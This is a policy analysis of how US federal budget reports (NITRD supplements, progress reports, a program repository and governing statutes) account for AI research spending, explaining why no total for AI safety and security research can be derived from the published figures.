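Supplemental funds explain about a tenth of the difference between the enacted and actual figures. The enacted figure excludes them, while the actual figure includes $78.3 million in core AI. The crosscut probably includes another $19.2 million, which the earlier supplement listed separately for Air Force research on communications and cybersecurity. Some of the supplemental money may only have been reported under a different year. The NITRD budget data list the FDA's $47.5 million, which accounts for nearly all of the agency's increase, under FY2023, but the later supplement lists it under FY2024.

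NSF's enacted figure for FY2024 seems to have been too low from the start. NSF reported core AI spending of $537.7 million for FY2023 and $400.1 million for FY2024 as enacted, but its actual figure for FY2024 was $550.0 million. That amount includes the $30.8 million in supplemental funds, and without them core AI spending stayed close to the FY2023 level. NSF funds researchers' proposals, so it cannot know in advance how many of the successful ones will be about AI. NITRD makes a similar point in explaining why actual spending on computing research tends to exceed the amounts requested, although it does not mention this revision.

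The increase at NIH, by contrast, came mostly from counting more of its data management budget as AI. NIH raised the share it counted as AI from about 30 to about 40 percent. The amount counted as AI grew by $135.5 million, although the data management budget grew by only $17.8 million. NIH's core AI figure barely changed.

The Department of Energy appears to have reclassified its FY2024 spending between the two supplements. Its figure for high-capability computing research fell by $358.5 million and its figure for computing infrastructure rose by $336.8 million, which looks like a transfer from one area to the other. AI spending under cybersecurity also rose from zero in the enacted figures to $38.1 million in the actual figures, and AI spending under computing infrastructure rose from zero to $51.2 million. Some of the AI increase may be new research rather than reclassified work, but the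 tables do not show how much.

Wider coverage may explain the increase in the health research agency's figures. It had earlier reported $50.6 million, all under AI, but in the later supplement it reported $141.9 million across four program areas and counted almost all of it as AI. The figure for Veterans Affairs rose from about $10 million to almost $50 million and stayed there, which suggests a new way of counting, although a new program would produce the same pattern. The increases at the Defense Department and the nuclear security agency are equally hard to explain from the tables.

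The totals suggest that much of the revision came from how agencies counted AI spending. All computing research in the NITRD tables grew by $808.7 million between the enacted and actual figures for FY2024, less than the increase in AI alone. At least $125 million must therefore have moved from other subjects to AI, because agencies changed either their projects or their labels. In the 11 areas outside core AI, the share that agencies counted as AI rose from 13.8 to 18.6 percent. If that share had stayed the same, the crosscut would have grown by about $50 million instead of $485.8 million.

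The published rules do not explain the higher share. NITRD records a review of the program areas for FY2025 but no changes, and the examples of how to separate AI from other subjects are the same in both cycles. Either agencies received new, unpublished instructions or they applied the old ones more broadly.

This makes recent growth hard to measure. With supplemental funds included, AI spending seems to have risen by 22 percent, from $3,206.6 million in FY2023 to $3,911.3 million in FY2024. But the FY2023 figure predates the revision, and the later supplement does not restate it, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in how spending was counted.

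### What the tables leave out

The budget reports do not include classified research. Their coverage of defense spending has been fuller since the FY2023 supplement, but only for unclassified programs, and no public source shows how much classified AI research there is.

Several organizations take part in NITRD but have no row in the budget tables, including the National Security Agency and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also participates, but NITRD does not name it among the organizations in the Defense Department's total. If any of them pays for research on securing AI systems, the tables do not show it.

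Agencies with a row in the tables may not report funding for every area where they work. The Department of Transportation, for example, has activities in robotics and autonomous systems but does not currently report funding for them. The lists of contributing agencies also do not always match the tables. The FY2026 supplement lists the National Telecommunications and Information Administration among the agencies reporting under AI, but the table shows no AI amount for it. The National Institute of Justice is not on that list, but the table shows $7.6 million for it under AI.

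Some AI research may be in the tables but missing from the AI total. DARPA reports no AI crosscut for any year from FY2023 to FY2026, although it spends heavily in other areas, including a requested $1,001.2 million for electronics in FY2026. One of its programs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, dealt with a subject at the center of the safety strategy and ended around FY2024. In the FY2025 supplement, NITRD attributed two decreases at DARPA partly to the end of this program, one of $32.8 million under AI and one of $21.0 million under data management.

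Either NITRD repeated the explanation by mistake, or DARPA divided the program's money between the two areas. If it did, the part under data management should have appeared in the AI crosscut, but DARPA reported nothing there.

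## Why program-area totals cannot be converted into a safety total

Calculating a total for the safety strategy from the published totals would require a crosswalk, a table with the nine strategies as rows and the 12 program areas as columns. Each cell would show how much of a program area's AI money goes to one strategy, and the fourth row would add up to the total for Strategy 4.

The National Science and Technology Council publishes the sum of each column but none of the cells. For the FY2026 request, a shortened crosswalk looks like this, in millions of dollars:

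| | Core AI | AI in cybersecurity and privacy | AI in robotics | AI in the other nine areas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety strategy | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Other eight strategies | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Published total | 1,834.0 | 65.6 | 26.3 | 896.9 | 2,822.8 |

The full crosswalk has 108 cells and 12 known column sums. In each column, eight of the nine cells could hold any amounts that together do not exceed the sum, and the ninth would hold the remainder, which leaves 96 amounts undetermined across the 12 columns.

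The supplement also divides each column among agencies, but an agency's amount for AI does not show its safety spending either. Empty cells are more useful for placing individual programs, because an agency that reports nothing in a program area can have no safety research counted there.

Program areas other than AI may also include safety spending. Under cybersecurity and privacy, the National Science and Technology Council particularly emphasizes "promoting resilient and secure AI". Under networked physical systems, it emphasizes "assured autonomy", which roughly means autonomous machines with evidence that they will behave as intended. The robotics description includes the physical safety and reliability of autonomous systems. All three subjects could fit Strategy 4.

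### Two invented allocations

The safety amounts in the next table are invented, and only the last row comes from the supplement. In allocation A, safety research gets 2 percent of core AI and none of the AI crosscut. In allocation B, it gets 20 percent of core AI and 10 percent of the crosscut. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation A (invented): safety | 36.7 | 0 | 36.7 |
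| Allocation A (invented): everything else | 1,797.3 | 988.8 | 2,786.1 |
| Allocation B (invented): safety | 366.8 | 98.9 | 465.7 |
| Allocation B (invented): everything else | 1,467.2 | 889.9 | 2,357.1 |
| Published total, FY2026 request | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

Safety research gets about $37 million (1.3 percent of the AI total) in allocation A and about $466 million (16.5 percent) in allocation B, almost 13 times as much. Both allocations fit the published totals exactly, because any money not assigned to safety research is assigned to everything else. The totals would also fit if safety research received nothing or the whole $2.8 billion.

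The totals also do not show whether safety funding rose or fell. The core AI request for FY2026 is 22 percent below the FY2025 estimate. If safety research made up 1 percent of the FY2025 estimate and 2 percent of the FY2026 request (also invented shares), its funding would rise by more than half, from $23.6 million to $36.7 million, while the total fell.

Other documents narrow the range only a little. A table in the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) marks 11 agencies as doing work under Strategy 4. If every other agency spends nothing on it, the maximum possible safety spending within core AI in FY2026 drops by only 9 percent, from $1,834.0 million to $1,673.1 million, because the 11 agencies include nearly all the large funders of AI research.

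Even this small reduction may be too large. The Department of Transportation has no mark for Strategy 4 in the July 2024 progress report, but four months later NITRD listed two of the department's centers for research on automated vehicles under that strategy in an appendix to the FY2025 supplement.

### Projects that count more than once

The arithmetic so far assumes that each dollar belongs to one strategy. Agencies follow a rule that assigns each dollar to one program area, but no such rule exists for strategies. The National Science and Technology Council notes in the progress report that some activities contribute to several strategies.

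Suppose an agency spends $10 million on a benchmark for dangerous capabilities and $5 million on a study of a hospital's biased prediction software. It counts the full cost of the benchmark under both Strategies 4 and 6, and the full cost of the hospital study under both Strategies 3 and 4. The totals are $5 million for Strategy 3, $15 million for Strategy 4 and $10 million for Strategy 6, which add up to $30 million, although the agency spent only $15 million. Because of this double counting, subtracting the totals for the other eight strategies from the agency's AI spending would not give the amount spent on safety.

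Real programs overlap in the same way. The appendix to the FY2025 supplement is the closest thing to a published crosswalk, because NITRD used it to sort programs in the AI area under the nine strategies. It has 17 entries under Strategy 4 but gives no dollar amounts. One of the 17, Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice, helps organizations analyze shared data without exposing private information. NITRD also lists it under Strategy 5 and under two other program areas (communication networks, and cybersecurity and privacy), so its full budget cannot be in all three areas.

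Only part of some programs belongs in the safety row. The National Science and Technology Council describes NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, one of the agency's largest, under Strategy 4 as "not an AI-specific program", although its projects range from detecting deepfakes to making AI systems less prone to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Within the AI part of its cybersecurity and privacy spending, NSF does not separate research on securing AI from research that uses AI to secure other things.

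The appendix also applies the nine strategies only to the AI area. NITRD sorts cybersecurity programs by the priorities of a separate cybersecurity research plan, one of which is "Realize Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". A total of only the programs under Strategy 4 would miss the programs listed under that priority.

The second limit is that a program's place in the appendix does not show which area its money is reported in. NITRD warns that it put some programs in the education list even though agencies report the money in other areas. The other lists have no such warning, but the same mismatch seems to occur in them. For example, the human interaction list includes a NIST project on evaluating generative AI, but NIST counted none of its spending in that area as AI from FY2024 to FY2026. The AI list also includes programs of the Patent and Trademark Office, which has no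 row in the budget tables for those years.

### Where five real programs could fit

The progress report places the following five programs under Strategy 4. That classification is a judgment, but it gives their row in the crosswalk. Their column must be inferred from each program's subject, NITRD's rules and the agency's spending. The next table shows actual FY2024 spending in millions of dollars, with the part the agency counted as AI in parentheses. All spending in the AI area counts as AI.

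| Agency | AI | Cybersecurity and privacy | Networked physical systems | Robotics | Software quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 322.3 | 185.4 (0) | none | none | none |
| Homeland Security | 15.6 | 24.4 (16.0) | 3.6 (0.9) | 1.5 (0) | 0.8 (0) |
| NASA | 4.0 | none | 5.3 (0) | 24.8 (0) | 1.8 (0) |
| NIST | 41.6 | 92.8 (0.9) | 8.7 (0) | 11.5 (5.5) | 3.0 (0) |

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program produced an AI system that warns a landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the system gave no false alarms and missed no objects in eight test flights, which is a small test for a safety system. The work could fit under AI, because NITRD counts general methods for machine vision there. It could also fit under robotics, because it would help aircraft fly without pilots, or under networked physical systems, where the FY2026 supplement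 mentions assured autonomy.

DARPA reported nothing under robotics or networked physical systems from FY2024 to FY2026. If it classified its work the same way in earlier years, it most likely reported the program under AI. No document confirms this, and the program is not among those that NITRD listed under Strategy 4 for FY2025.

Researchers in DARPA's Semantic Forensics program built a model that detects manipulated video from signs such as a speaker's lips being slightly out of sync with the voice. Its average precision was nearly 90 percent. Going by NITRD's examples, the program's work on machine vision methods belongs under AI, but its use of AI to protect people from deception is closer to cybersecurity.

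DARPA reports large amounts in both the AI area and the cybersecurity and privacy area, and no document shows which one includes Semantic Forensics. If DARPA put the program under cybersecurity and privacy, its money is not in the AI total, because DARPA reports no AI crosscut.

The program's placement in its row is also debatable. The program uses AI to detect doctored media and does not make AI systems safer, so it would fit better under Strategy 3 and does not meet the narrow definition of safety research.

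**Software verification and validation (NASA).** NASA researchers use mathematical proofs to verify the software of autonomous systems for aviation and space exploration. They also build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The work could fit under software quality, networked physical systems, robotics or AI.

NASA does not count any of its FY2024 spending in the first three of those areas as AI. If the verification work is in one of them, it is outside the AI total, even though the National Science and Technology Council presents it as AI safety work. If it is under AI, it is part of a $4.0 million total that also covers NASA's other AI research, which according to NITRD includes programs on wildfires and asteroid impacts. It is not clear from the public documents where the work is counted, so the published AI total is not a firm ceiling on safety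 spending.

The Department of Homeland Security held a workshop on adversarial AI, a term that covers both attacks that make an AI system fail and attackers' own use of AI. It then began research on countermeasures and on ways to test its own systems. Under NITRD's rules, cybersecurity problems unique to AI belong in the AI area. These seem to include attacks that exploit how a model learns.

The available evidence suggests that the department's research on protecting its models from adversarial attacks is counted under cybersecurity and privacy. NITRD's FY2025 appendix lists what appears to be the same line of research in that area, and the department reported its request for "AI security and assurance" there too. It reports more AI funding in that area than under AI, and the gap has grown. For FY2026, it requested $31.0 million for AI-related cybersecurity research and $8.7 million under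 AI.

The $31.0 million is nearly half of all the AI money that agencies report under cybersecurity and privacy, but it is not a usable minimum for safety spending. The department also has a program that uses AI to automate the analysis of cyberattacks, which does not make AI safer. The supplement does not show how the money is divided between that program and safety work.

NIST's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was created to develop ways to measure AI safety, with help from a consortium of more than 200 members. Two documents published four months apart classify it differently. The progress report lists it under Strategy 4, while NITRD's FY2025 appendix lists it under Strategies 3 and 8, and again under cybersecurity and privacy, but not under Strategy 4.

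The center's money is most likely in the AI program area, whose definition includes testing AI systems. NIST counted only $0.9 million of its cybersecurity and privacy spending as AI in FY2024 and none in the two later years. If the center's money were in cybersecurity and privacy, NIST would be treating the government's main AI testing center as something other than AI research. That would be odd, but the published tables don't rule it out.

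Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which developed defenses against attacks on machine learning models, is the only DARPA program on AI security whose effect is visible in the budget reports. NITRD linked the program's end to decreases in two program areas. The National Science and Technology Council's progress report lists it under Strategy 5, on shared datasets and testing environments, apparently because it also produced a public testbed and a benchmarking dataset. A total of the programs listed under Strategy 4 would therefore omit it, although defending models against attack is one of that strategy's main subjects.

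### What NITRD means by "aligns"

NITRD says its accounting "aligns" AI investments with the 2019 plan's strategies. This is mostly accurate if it means that the AI total covers roughly the same research as the plan, but the accounts do not match spending to individual strategies.

The main table on NITRD's AI investments page has a column for each of the 12 program areas but none for any strategy. It divides the FY2025 request of $3,316.1 million into $1,954.5 million for core AI and $1,361.6 million for the other areas.

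Strategy 7, on the AI research workforce, comes closest to having its own figure, because education and workforce is a program area. NITRD reports $85.7 million for the AI part of that area in the FY2025 request. But this figure is a poor match for the strategy, because agencies report some workforce programs elsewhere, and some of the money in the area goes to using AI in education rather than training AI researchers. One example is a research institute that develops AI to help speech therapists in schools.

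NITRD's page also has a table for one group of programs, the National AI Research Institutes, with a request of $72.3 million for FY2025. This figure does not fill a row of the crosswalk either, because the institutes, which are groups of universities and other partners, work on different subjects and NITRD lists them under several strategies. For example, one studies trust in AI and is listed under Strategies 3 and 8, while another develops AI agents to defend computer networks and is listed under Strategy 4. The combined request does not show how much of the money is for safety.

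The claim is more plausible for the total, because core AI includes the subjects of Strategies 1 to 6 and the AI crosscut adds related work. If the government doubled its research on the plan's priorities, the AI total would almost certainly rise.

The AI area and the plan do not cover exactly the same research, though. The plan covers research on robots, but agencies report it under robotics and decide for themselves how much of it to count as AI. In FY2024, NIST counted almost half of its robotics spending as AI, while NASA counted none. The AI area also matched the plan less closely when the reporting began, before its definition included the strategies' subjects. NITRD also still cites the 2019 plan next to budget figures from 2024, a year after the third plan replaced it.

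In the FY2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council similarly describes the AI request as a "targeted alignment" with the priorities of the AI Action Plan. The tables give no amounts for those priorities either, so readers cannot check how much of the request would pay for the research on interpretability, control and robustness that the Action Plan calls for.

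## What agencies report by strategy

Besides budget tables, NITRD has published two progress reports and an online directory that sort agencies' AI research by strategy, and the FY2025 supplement has an appendix of programs. These documents list agencies and programs that work on the safety strategy, but none is known to give the total cost of that work.

### The first progress report

The White House released the *2016–2019 Progress Report* on November 20, 2019, five months after the second strategic plan. The announcement, reproduced in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), called the report the "first periodic compilation" of federal AI research in line with the national strategy. According to ExecutiveGov, the report summarized the investments of 23 federal bodies under the eight strategies of the 2019 plan. NITRD arranged it by strategy, then by sector, then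 by agency.

The entries describe activities, although the word "investments" suggests a financial report. MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds* quotes a passage in which the government calls them "highlights" that "offer a glimpse" of federal AI research. Readers cannot tell how much an agency left out. Even if every highlight listed its cost, the total would not be the cost of a strategy.

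The material on ethics, Strategy 3, illustrates the level of detail. Officials wrote that "a number of" agencies had started ethics research programs, a description that Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) called "far from specific". One featured example was an NSF-funded study, which found that common fairness criteria generally do not improve people's well-being over time and can harm them. The example does not show how many fairness projects NSF funded or what they cost.

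The report probably contains no amounts by strategy. NITRD's summary, the White House announcement and the coverage in MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov do not mention any, even though the announcement praised the "breadth and depth of Federal AI investments", which dollar figures would have helped show. Officials also had little spending data to break down by strategy, since the first government-wide AI figures had come out only two months earlier.

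### The table of marks

The second progress report, for 2020–2024, came out in July 2024 and follows the nine strategies of the 2023 plan. It opens with a table of 21 agencies and nine strategies. An X means "some level of effort" by the agency, in the words of the National Science and Technology Council. The marks add up as follows:

| Strategy | Agencies marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | 18 |
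| 2. Human-AI collaboration | 13 |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | 13 |
| 4. Safety and security | 11 |
| 5. Datasets and testing environments | 13 |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | 11 |
| 7. Workforce | 13 |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | 12 |
| 9. International collaboration | 12 |

The 11 agencies marked for Strategy 4 are DARPA, the rest of the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's Office of Science, NASA, NIH, NIST, NSF, Veterans Affairs, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

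Safety and security (Strategy 4) ties with standards for the fewest marks, but the number of agencies working on a strategy is a poor guide to its funding. The 11 agencies marked for Strategy 4 account for 91 percent of the core AI request for FY2026, so it could in principle receive more than a strategy with 13 marks.

The marks also say little about any one agency's priorities. Homeland Security, the Defense Department, NIH, NIST and NSF have a mark for every strategy. The next table sets the number of marks beside the core AI spending in the FY2026 supplement for some of the agencies:

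| Agency | Strategies marked, out of nine | Core AI, FY2024 actual ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 9 | 550.0 |
| NIST | 9 | 41.6 |
| Homeland Security | 9 | 15.6 |
| DARPA | 5 | 322.3 |
| NASA | 5 | 4.0 |

NSF spent 35 times as much on core AI as Homeland Security, but both have nine marks. DARPA spent about 80 times as much as NASA, but both have five.

### What earns a mark

"Some level of effort" has no minimum, and the activities that the National Science and Technology Council describes under Strategy 4 differ enormously in size. NTIA's only mark in the table is for this strategy, and it reflects a request for public comments on how audits and certifications could show that AI systems work as their makers claim. The agency received 1,476 comments. This was policy work rather than research, and NTIA reports no AI research spending in the FY2026 supplement.

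NSF does much more but gets the same X. It has a large cybersecurity program and another program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which funds research on AI systems that meet a safety specification with high confidence. Researchers must support any claim of safety with rigorous evidence, including mathematical proof or analysis confirmed by experiments.

Homeland Security's entry includes a workshop on adversarial AI and the research that followed, but the workshop alone could have earned the department its mark. Veterans Affairs reports that it "continues to evaluate how best to incorporate" safety and security into its framework for trustworthy AI. A table with spending amounts would distinguish these cases.

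A mark also does not show who pays. NIST runs TrojAI on behalf of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which has no column in the table and no row in the budget supplement. In this public challenge, teams try to detect AI models that were trained on contaminated data and may contain hidden behaviors. NSF runs Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so the program's full budget would presumably overstate the federal contribution.

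Some agencies may be missing from the table. In March 2025, NITRD said its AI working group had 32 agencies, 11 more than the table has columns. Grouping may explain part of the difference, since the Defense Department's single column covers research by several military services.

Even if every activity in the report had a dollar figure, the total would not match any fiscal year and would cover only part of the research. The National Science and Technology Council says the report is "not meant to be exhaustive" and leaves out some smaller, cross-sector and classified work. Despite the dates in its title, the report emphasizes work since the 2023 plan came out. The categories also changed while it was being prepared. In November 2022, NITRD told Congress that agencies were writing about their progress toward the goals of the 2019 plan, but the published version follows the 2023 plan.

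### The spending chart next to the table

Right after the table, the report charts total AI research spending from FY2018 to FY2024. The chart separates core AI from the AI crosscut, except in FY2018, when no crosscut figure was available, but it does not divide either one by strategy. The report therefore shows which agencies work on safety and how much the government spends on AI research in total, but not how much of that spending goes to safety.

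The chart cannot support a conclusion about safety, because spending on AI could have doubled with none of the increase going to safety. The National Science and Technology Council nevertheless wrote that the growth in spending "reflects the federal government's commitment to advancing safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI".

Some of the growth was probably not new spending, because the chart draws on the budget supplements, whose coverage widened over the period. In the FY2023 supplement, NITRD attributes that year's $1.8 billion rise in the computing request to the Defense Department and DARPA reporting AI figures in that cycle. It adds that DARPA had also begun to report electronics figures.

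Footnotes in the progress report link to dollar amounts for a few particular awards. One in the chapter on Strategy 4 links to an Energy Department announcement of $1 million for AI research on privacy. Under Strategy 1, the report mentions 14 data and AI projects at the department's scientific facilities without giving their cost, but the footnote links to an announcement of $37 million. The department evidently knew what these projects cost, but the figure was not published in the progress report itself.

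### The research program repository

The AI Research Program Repository is an online directory for researchers looking for grants or partners. NITRD announced it on December 17, 2021, although the FY2023 supplement gives its launch date as February 2022. According to an early description in NITRD's *AI Research Program Repository*, it had 140 programs, which users could filter by the strategies of the 2019 plan. By March 2025 it had more than 220 programs, and the filters used the strategies in the second progress report.

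Of the official sources, this one comes closest to letting someone look up the safety strategy directly. Users can filter by agency and strategy, and each entry has fields for the program's title, description, keywords, funding agency and other sponsors. NITRD did not include a field for the funding amount, so a search for Strategy 4 would produce a list of programs, and the user would have to find each budget elsewhere.

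Another field in the repository, "Designation", labels each program as "core AI" or "other AI". Core AI here means research that advances the foundations of AI, while other AI means research inspired by a particular use, such as cybersecurity or the discovery of new materials. The budget supplement defines core AI differently, as whatever agencies report in the AI program area. NASA's program on wildfires, for example, would presumably be "other AI" in the repository, but NITRD lists it under the AI program area. Adding up the repository's core AI programs would therefore not reproduce the core AI budget.

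The directory also appears to have been designed to leave out some kinds of work. NITRD called it a comprehensive list of active federal AI research programs in the FY2023 supplement, but elsewhere described its contents as grant programs and opportunities for collaboration. Research that government scientists do themselves, such as NIST's testing of AI models, may not fit the second description.

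NITRD no longer seems to maintain the repository. It had promised to add new programs as agencies announced them, but in April 2025 the NITRD page still listed April 29, 2024 as its last update. A list of active programs goes out of date quickly because grants end and agencies replace them. NITRD still included the repository among its inventories that month, along with a directory of places to test AI and portals for high-end computing and science education.

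By October 2026, only the education portal remained on NITRD's list. The repository may still exist at its old address, but NITRD no longer points people to it. The other two disappeared at the same time, which suggests a general clear-out rather than a decision about reporting by strategy.

### Has a figure ever appeared?

The government is not known to have published a spending total for Strategy 4. It would be too strong to say that agencies never reported this spending, because they may have sent the budget office estimates that never became public.

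The evidence is best for the recent supplements. The FY2025 supplement gives figures for FY2023 to FY2025, which NITRD announced as funding levels "by agency and Program Component Area". The supplement's appendix has 17 entries for Strategy 4, each consisting only of a name, a short description and the agencies involved.

The appendix's sorting is also loose in places. Its list for communication networks includes an NIH project that uses AI to assess stroke survivors' risk of falls. NITRD classified this project as long-term research on "future networks". If the rest of the appendix has similar entries, adding budget figures would produce precise totals for rather arbitrary groups of programs.

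The FY2023 supplement's table "Agency Investments in Administration Priorities" contains no amounts. It sorts selected programs by that year's White House research priorities, such as pandemic readiness and climate change, rather than by the AI strategies. For example, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, a program to find hidden attacks inside AI models, is clearly safety research. The table lists it under critical and emerging technologies, with a note connecting it to growth of the "inclusive 21st-century digital economy". The supplement's budget tables divide money by agency and program area, with separate tables for advanced wireless research and the National AI Research Institutes.

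The evidence for the FY2020 to FY2022 supplements is mostly indirect. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019), the FY2020 supplement covered computing research from FY2018 to FY2020 but gave AI figures only for the FY2020 request. The FY2023 supplement repeats the spending for FY2021 and FY2022 but does not divide it by strategy. NITRD's online dashboard covers several years and shows spending only by agency and program area. By October 2026, NITRD had relabeled the dashboard "SI R&D", apparently to follow the President's order on "Super Intelligence", but the categories were the same. One of the older supplements could contain a figure by strategy that NITRD never repeated, though this seems unlikely. Supplements published before September 2019 had no AI total to divide.

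Outside analysts have not filled the gap. SCSP (2024), a policy research group, had to piece together five years of federal AI research funding from agencies' budget requests and other sources. It complained that the government has no "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" of the money. The problem was worst for individual programs, partly because Congress often passes budgets late and keeps agencies running on temporary funding. Anyone trying to estimate Strategy 4 spending from a list of its programs would face the same difficulty with each of the 17 programs.

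A few published amounts relate to Strategy 4. They include a $1 million Energy Department award for privacy research, an increase that Homeland Security requested for AI security and several other things, and two DARPA decreases that NITRD linked partly to the end of a program on defending AI models. These amounts can't be meaningfully added together, because the first is an award, the second is a proposed change in a mixed budget, and the last two are cuts with more than one cause.

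## What the law requires agencies to report

Congress requires spending totals by agency and by program area, and no federal law or order is known to require a published total for each strategy. This partly explains why the figure for the safety strategy is missing. But the White House chooses the program areas and can add other breakdowns, so the law does not explain why it has not added one for AI safety.

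The main duties come from two acts of Congress and one executive order:

| Source of the duty | Spending to report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| High-Performance Computing Act, annual report | By agency and by program area | Congress |
| High-Performance Computing Act, agencies' budget submissions | By "element" of their computing research | OMB |
| National AI Initiative Act, annual report | For six departments and agencies | 15 congressional committees |
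| National AI Initiative Act, coordinated budget | No breakdown specified | OMB |
| Executive Order 13859 | By AI program | OMB and OSTP |

The more detailed figures go to offices within the White House, while Congress gets broader totals.

### The High-Performance Computing Act

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 created the program that became NITRD. Congress has amended the act several times, including in January 2017. The current text, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, defines program component areas as "the major subject areas" that group related projects, but does not list them. The director of OSTP must set goals for federal computing research and then establish these areas to "implement the goals".

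The director must also send Congress an annual report with the President's budget request. The report must give funding levels "for each participating agency, and for each Program Component Area" over three fiscal years. This requirement is the legal basis for the main tables in the budget supplement. Read literally, the Act would allow agencies and program areas to be listed separately. The supplement arguably does more, because it shows how each agency divides its money among the areas.

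The Act also requires reporting of funding levels for each "research area" supported under a separate section on large, long-term and interdisciplinary research. Safety research might qualify as such an area, but OSTP is not known to have treated it as one.

OSTP has a lot of freedom in choosing the program areas. The Act lists 16 things the computing program must do, and none of them mentions AI, yet AI has had its own area since FY2020. NITRD had also replaced its eight areas with ten, starting with the FY2017 budget. Agency heads must review the areas periodically. If the definition of an area changes, the annual report must describe and explain the change.

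A program area for AI safety would probably be legal too. "Major subject areas" is a loose term, and the existing area for cybersecurity and privacy is defined largely by its purpose of protecting people and systems. OSTP could also create a smaller category for safety within the AI area, like the one the National Science and Technology Council already has for advanced wireless research within communication networks. This would need no change in the law, but it would miss safety research that agencies report in other program areas.

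The Act separately requires strategic plans for computing research, with objectives, schedules and metrics. The annual report must describe how the objectives of each program area relate to those plans. It is unclear whether the AI plans are among them. They could be, since the Act requires plans for "emerging activities" in computing research, but the first AI plan came out before the 2017 amendments.

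Even if the AI plans count, the Act requires a description, not a spending amount. The appendix to the FY2025 supplement, which sorts AI programs by strategy without giving their cost, would be a reasonable way to meet this duty. The FY2026 supplement has no such appendix and does not mention the strategic plans. If the duty applies to the plans, the FY2026 supplement does not seem to meet it.

Agencies may have to give OMB more detail than the supplement contains. With its annual budget request, each agency must identify every "element" of its computing research that contributes to the program areas and state how much of the request is for that element. The Act does not define "element". An agency that treats each program as an element gives OMB amounts for individual AI safety programs, but one that treats all its work in a program area as a single element tells OMB little that is not in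 the supplement.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021. It created the National AI Initiative, a government-wide program of AI research and education, and set up an interagency committee to coordinate it.

The committee must write a strategic plan and update it at least every three years. According to the U.S. Code, the plan must set "goals, priorities, and metrics" for seven kinds of activity. One is research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". The plan must therefore cover safety, but it does not need a separate safety strategy. The Act combines the subjects of the existing plans' Strategies 3 and 4 in one kind of activity, so even a budget organized by the seven kinds would not show spending on Strategy 4 separately.

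The committee appears to have missed the deadline for the next update. The third plan came out in May 2023, so an update was due by May 2026, but none seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee* still required the update in March 2026.

The committee must also send Congress an annual report with a "summarized budget" for the Initiative. The budget has to cover two fiscal years and include "a disaggregation of spending" for the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, and for NSF.

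The most natural reading of the Act is that Congress wanted an amount for each of the six agencies, or 12 amounts over two years. A stricter reading is that each agency must also break down its own AI spending. But the Act names no categories, so a breakdown by program area would satisfy it just as well as a breakdown by strategy.

The budget supplement also serves as the annual report under both Acts. In the FY2026 edition, the National Science and Technology Council reported many more than 12 figures. The edition covers three years and includes agencies that the AI Act does not name, such as Homeland Security and NASA. These additional agencies account for less than 5 percent of the core AI request.

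The Act required the same supplement by July 31, 2025, 90 days after the President's budget request, but it was about nine months late.

Another provision comes closer to requiring figures by strategy. Each year the committee must propose a coordinated budget to OMB, with a "balance of funding across the Initiative" sufficient to meet the Initiative's goals and priorities. The strategic plan sets those priorities. The committee probably could not judge the balance without at least a rough idea of how much money each priority receives.

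One could argue from this that Congress expected estimates by priority to exist. I would not push the argument very far.

The Act does not tell the committee how to judge the balance, so the committee could rely on general impressions instead of figures. The Act also does not require anyone to publish the proposal.

### The advisory committees

The Act also created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), made up of outside experts who advise the President. Its mandate in the U.S. Code includes "the balance of activities and funding across the Initiative" and whether the Initiative adequately addresses safety and security. Members would need to know roughly how much money safety research receives to advise on whether the amount is enough.

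It is not clear whether the committee has ever asked agencies to report spending by strategy. Its first report (NAIAC, 2023) set out 14 objectives, including more funding and coordination for AI across the government and an "AI research and innovation observatory". Neither objective, as worded, is about how agencies account for their spending. The committee could have raised the matter in January 2025, when it drafted advice for the new Trump administration (NAIAC, 2025). Agencies would not have had to comply with such a request, because the committee is only advisory.

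The High-Performance Computing Act provides for a separate advisory committee on computing research, which must assess the balance between the parts of the program, "including funding levels for the Program Component Areas". Congress thus named the categories for judging the balance of computing research but did not name any for AI.

### Executive Order 13859

The most detailed reporting duty comes from *Executive Order 13859* (2019). Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations each year, agencies that fund or perform AI research must identify the programs to which the order's AI priority applies and estimate how much they will spend "on each such program". They send the estimates to the directors of OMB and OSTP through NITRD.

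If agencies have followed the order, the White House has had a list of AI programs with an estimated cost for each. The list could supply some of the amounts missing from the FY2025 appendix, including those for the 17 entries under Strategy 4. It would not directly give a total for the strategy, because some programs serve several strategies and agencies have some freedom to decide which programs the priority covers.

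The order does not mention program areas or the standard accounting method that NITRD says the order required. The agencies therefore seem to have created the AI program area as their own way of carrying out the order. The order defines AI broadly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which may be why NITRD also counts AI work in other program areas.

No estimates for individual programs under the order are known to be public, and the order does not require agencies to publish them. It does require OMB to publish a notice about access to federal data and to release a draft memorandum on AI regulation for public comment, which suggests that the White House chose not to require publication of the estimates. SCSP had trouble tracking individual programs in 2024, so annual estimates were probably not available.

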